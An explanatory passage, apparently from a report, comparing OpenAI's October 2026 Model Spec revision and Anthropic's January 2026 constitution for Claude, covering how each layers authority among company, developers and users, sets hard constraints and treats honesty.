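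On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI now says that it sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of constraints. This is close to Kirk and colleagues' 2023 scheme, with OpenAI setting the boundaries, a role its own 2023 statement gave to society.

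The new version also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, which makes it more important to distinguish what users explicitly choose from what the model infers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to its predecessor in both philosophy and practice. Among other criticisms, he says many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

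Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further if the business allows, for example by asking for blunt or harsh feedback. A short list of hard constraints, including a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, applies whatever anyone asks. On contested political questions, Claude gives balanced information by default and generally keeps its own opinions to itself, but a business can change this for purposes such as debate practice.

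Anthropic's constitution treats honesty as close to a hard constraint, but only for what Claude sincerely asserts. Persuasive essays and role-play that a user requests don't count as lies. Claude could therefore write the novelist a character who spreads a false claim about vaccines, but it should not confirm the claim as fact to a parent who asks it to. The constitution is closer to Gârbacea's position than OpenAI's March 2026 account, which lets users override truthfulness by explicit instruction.
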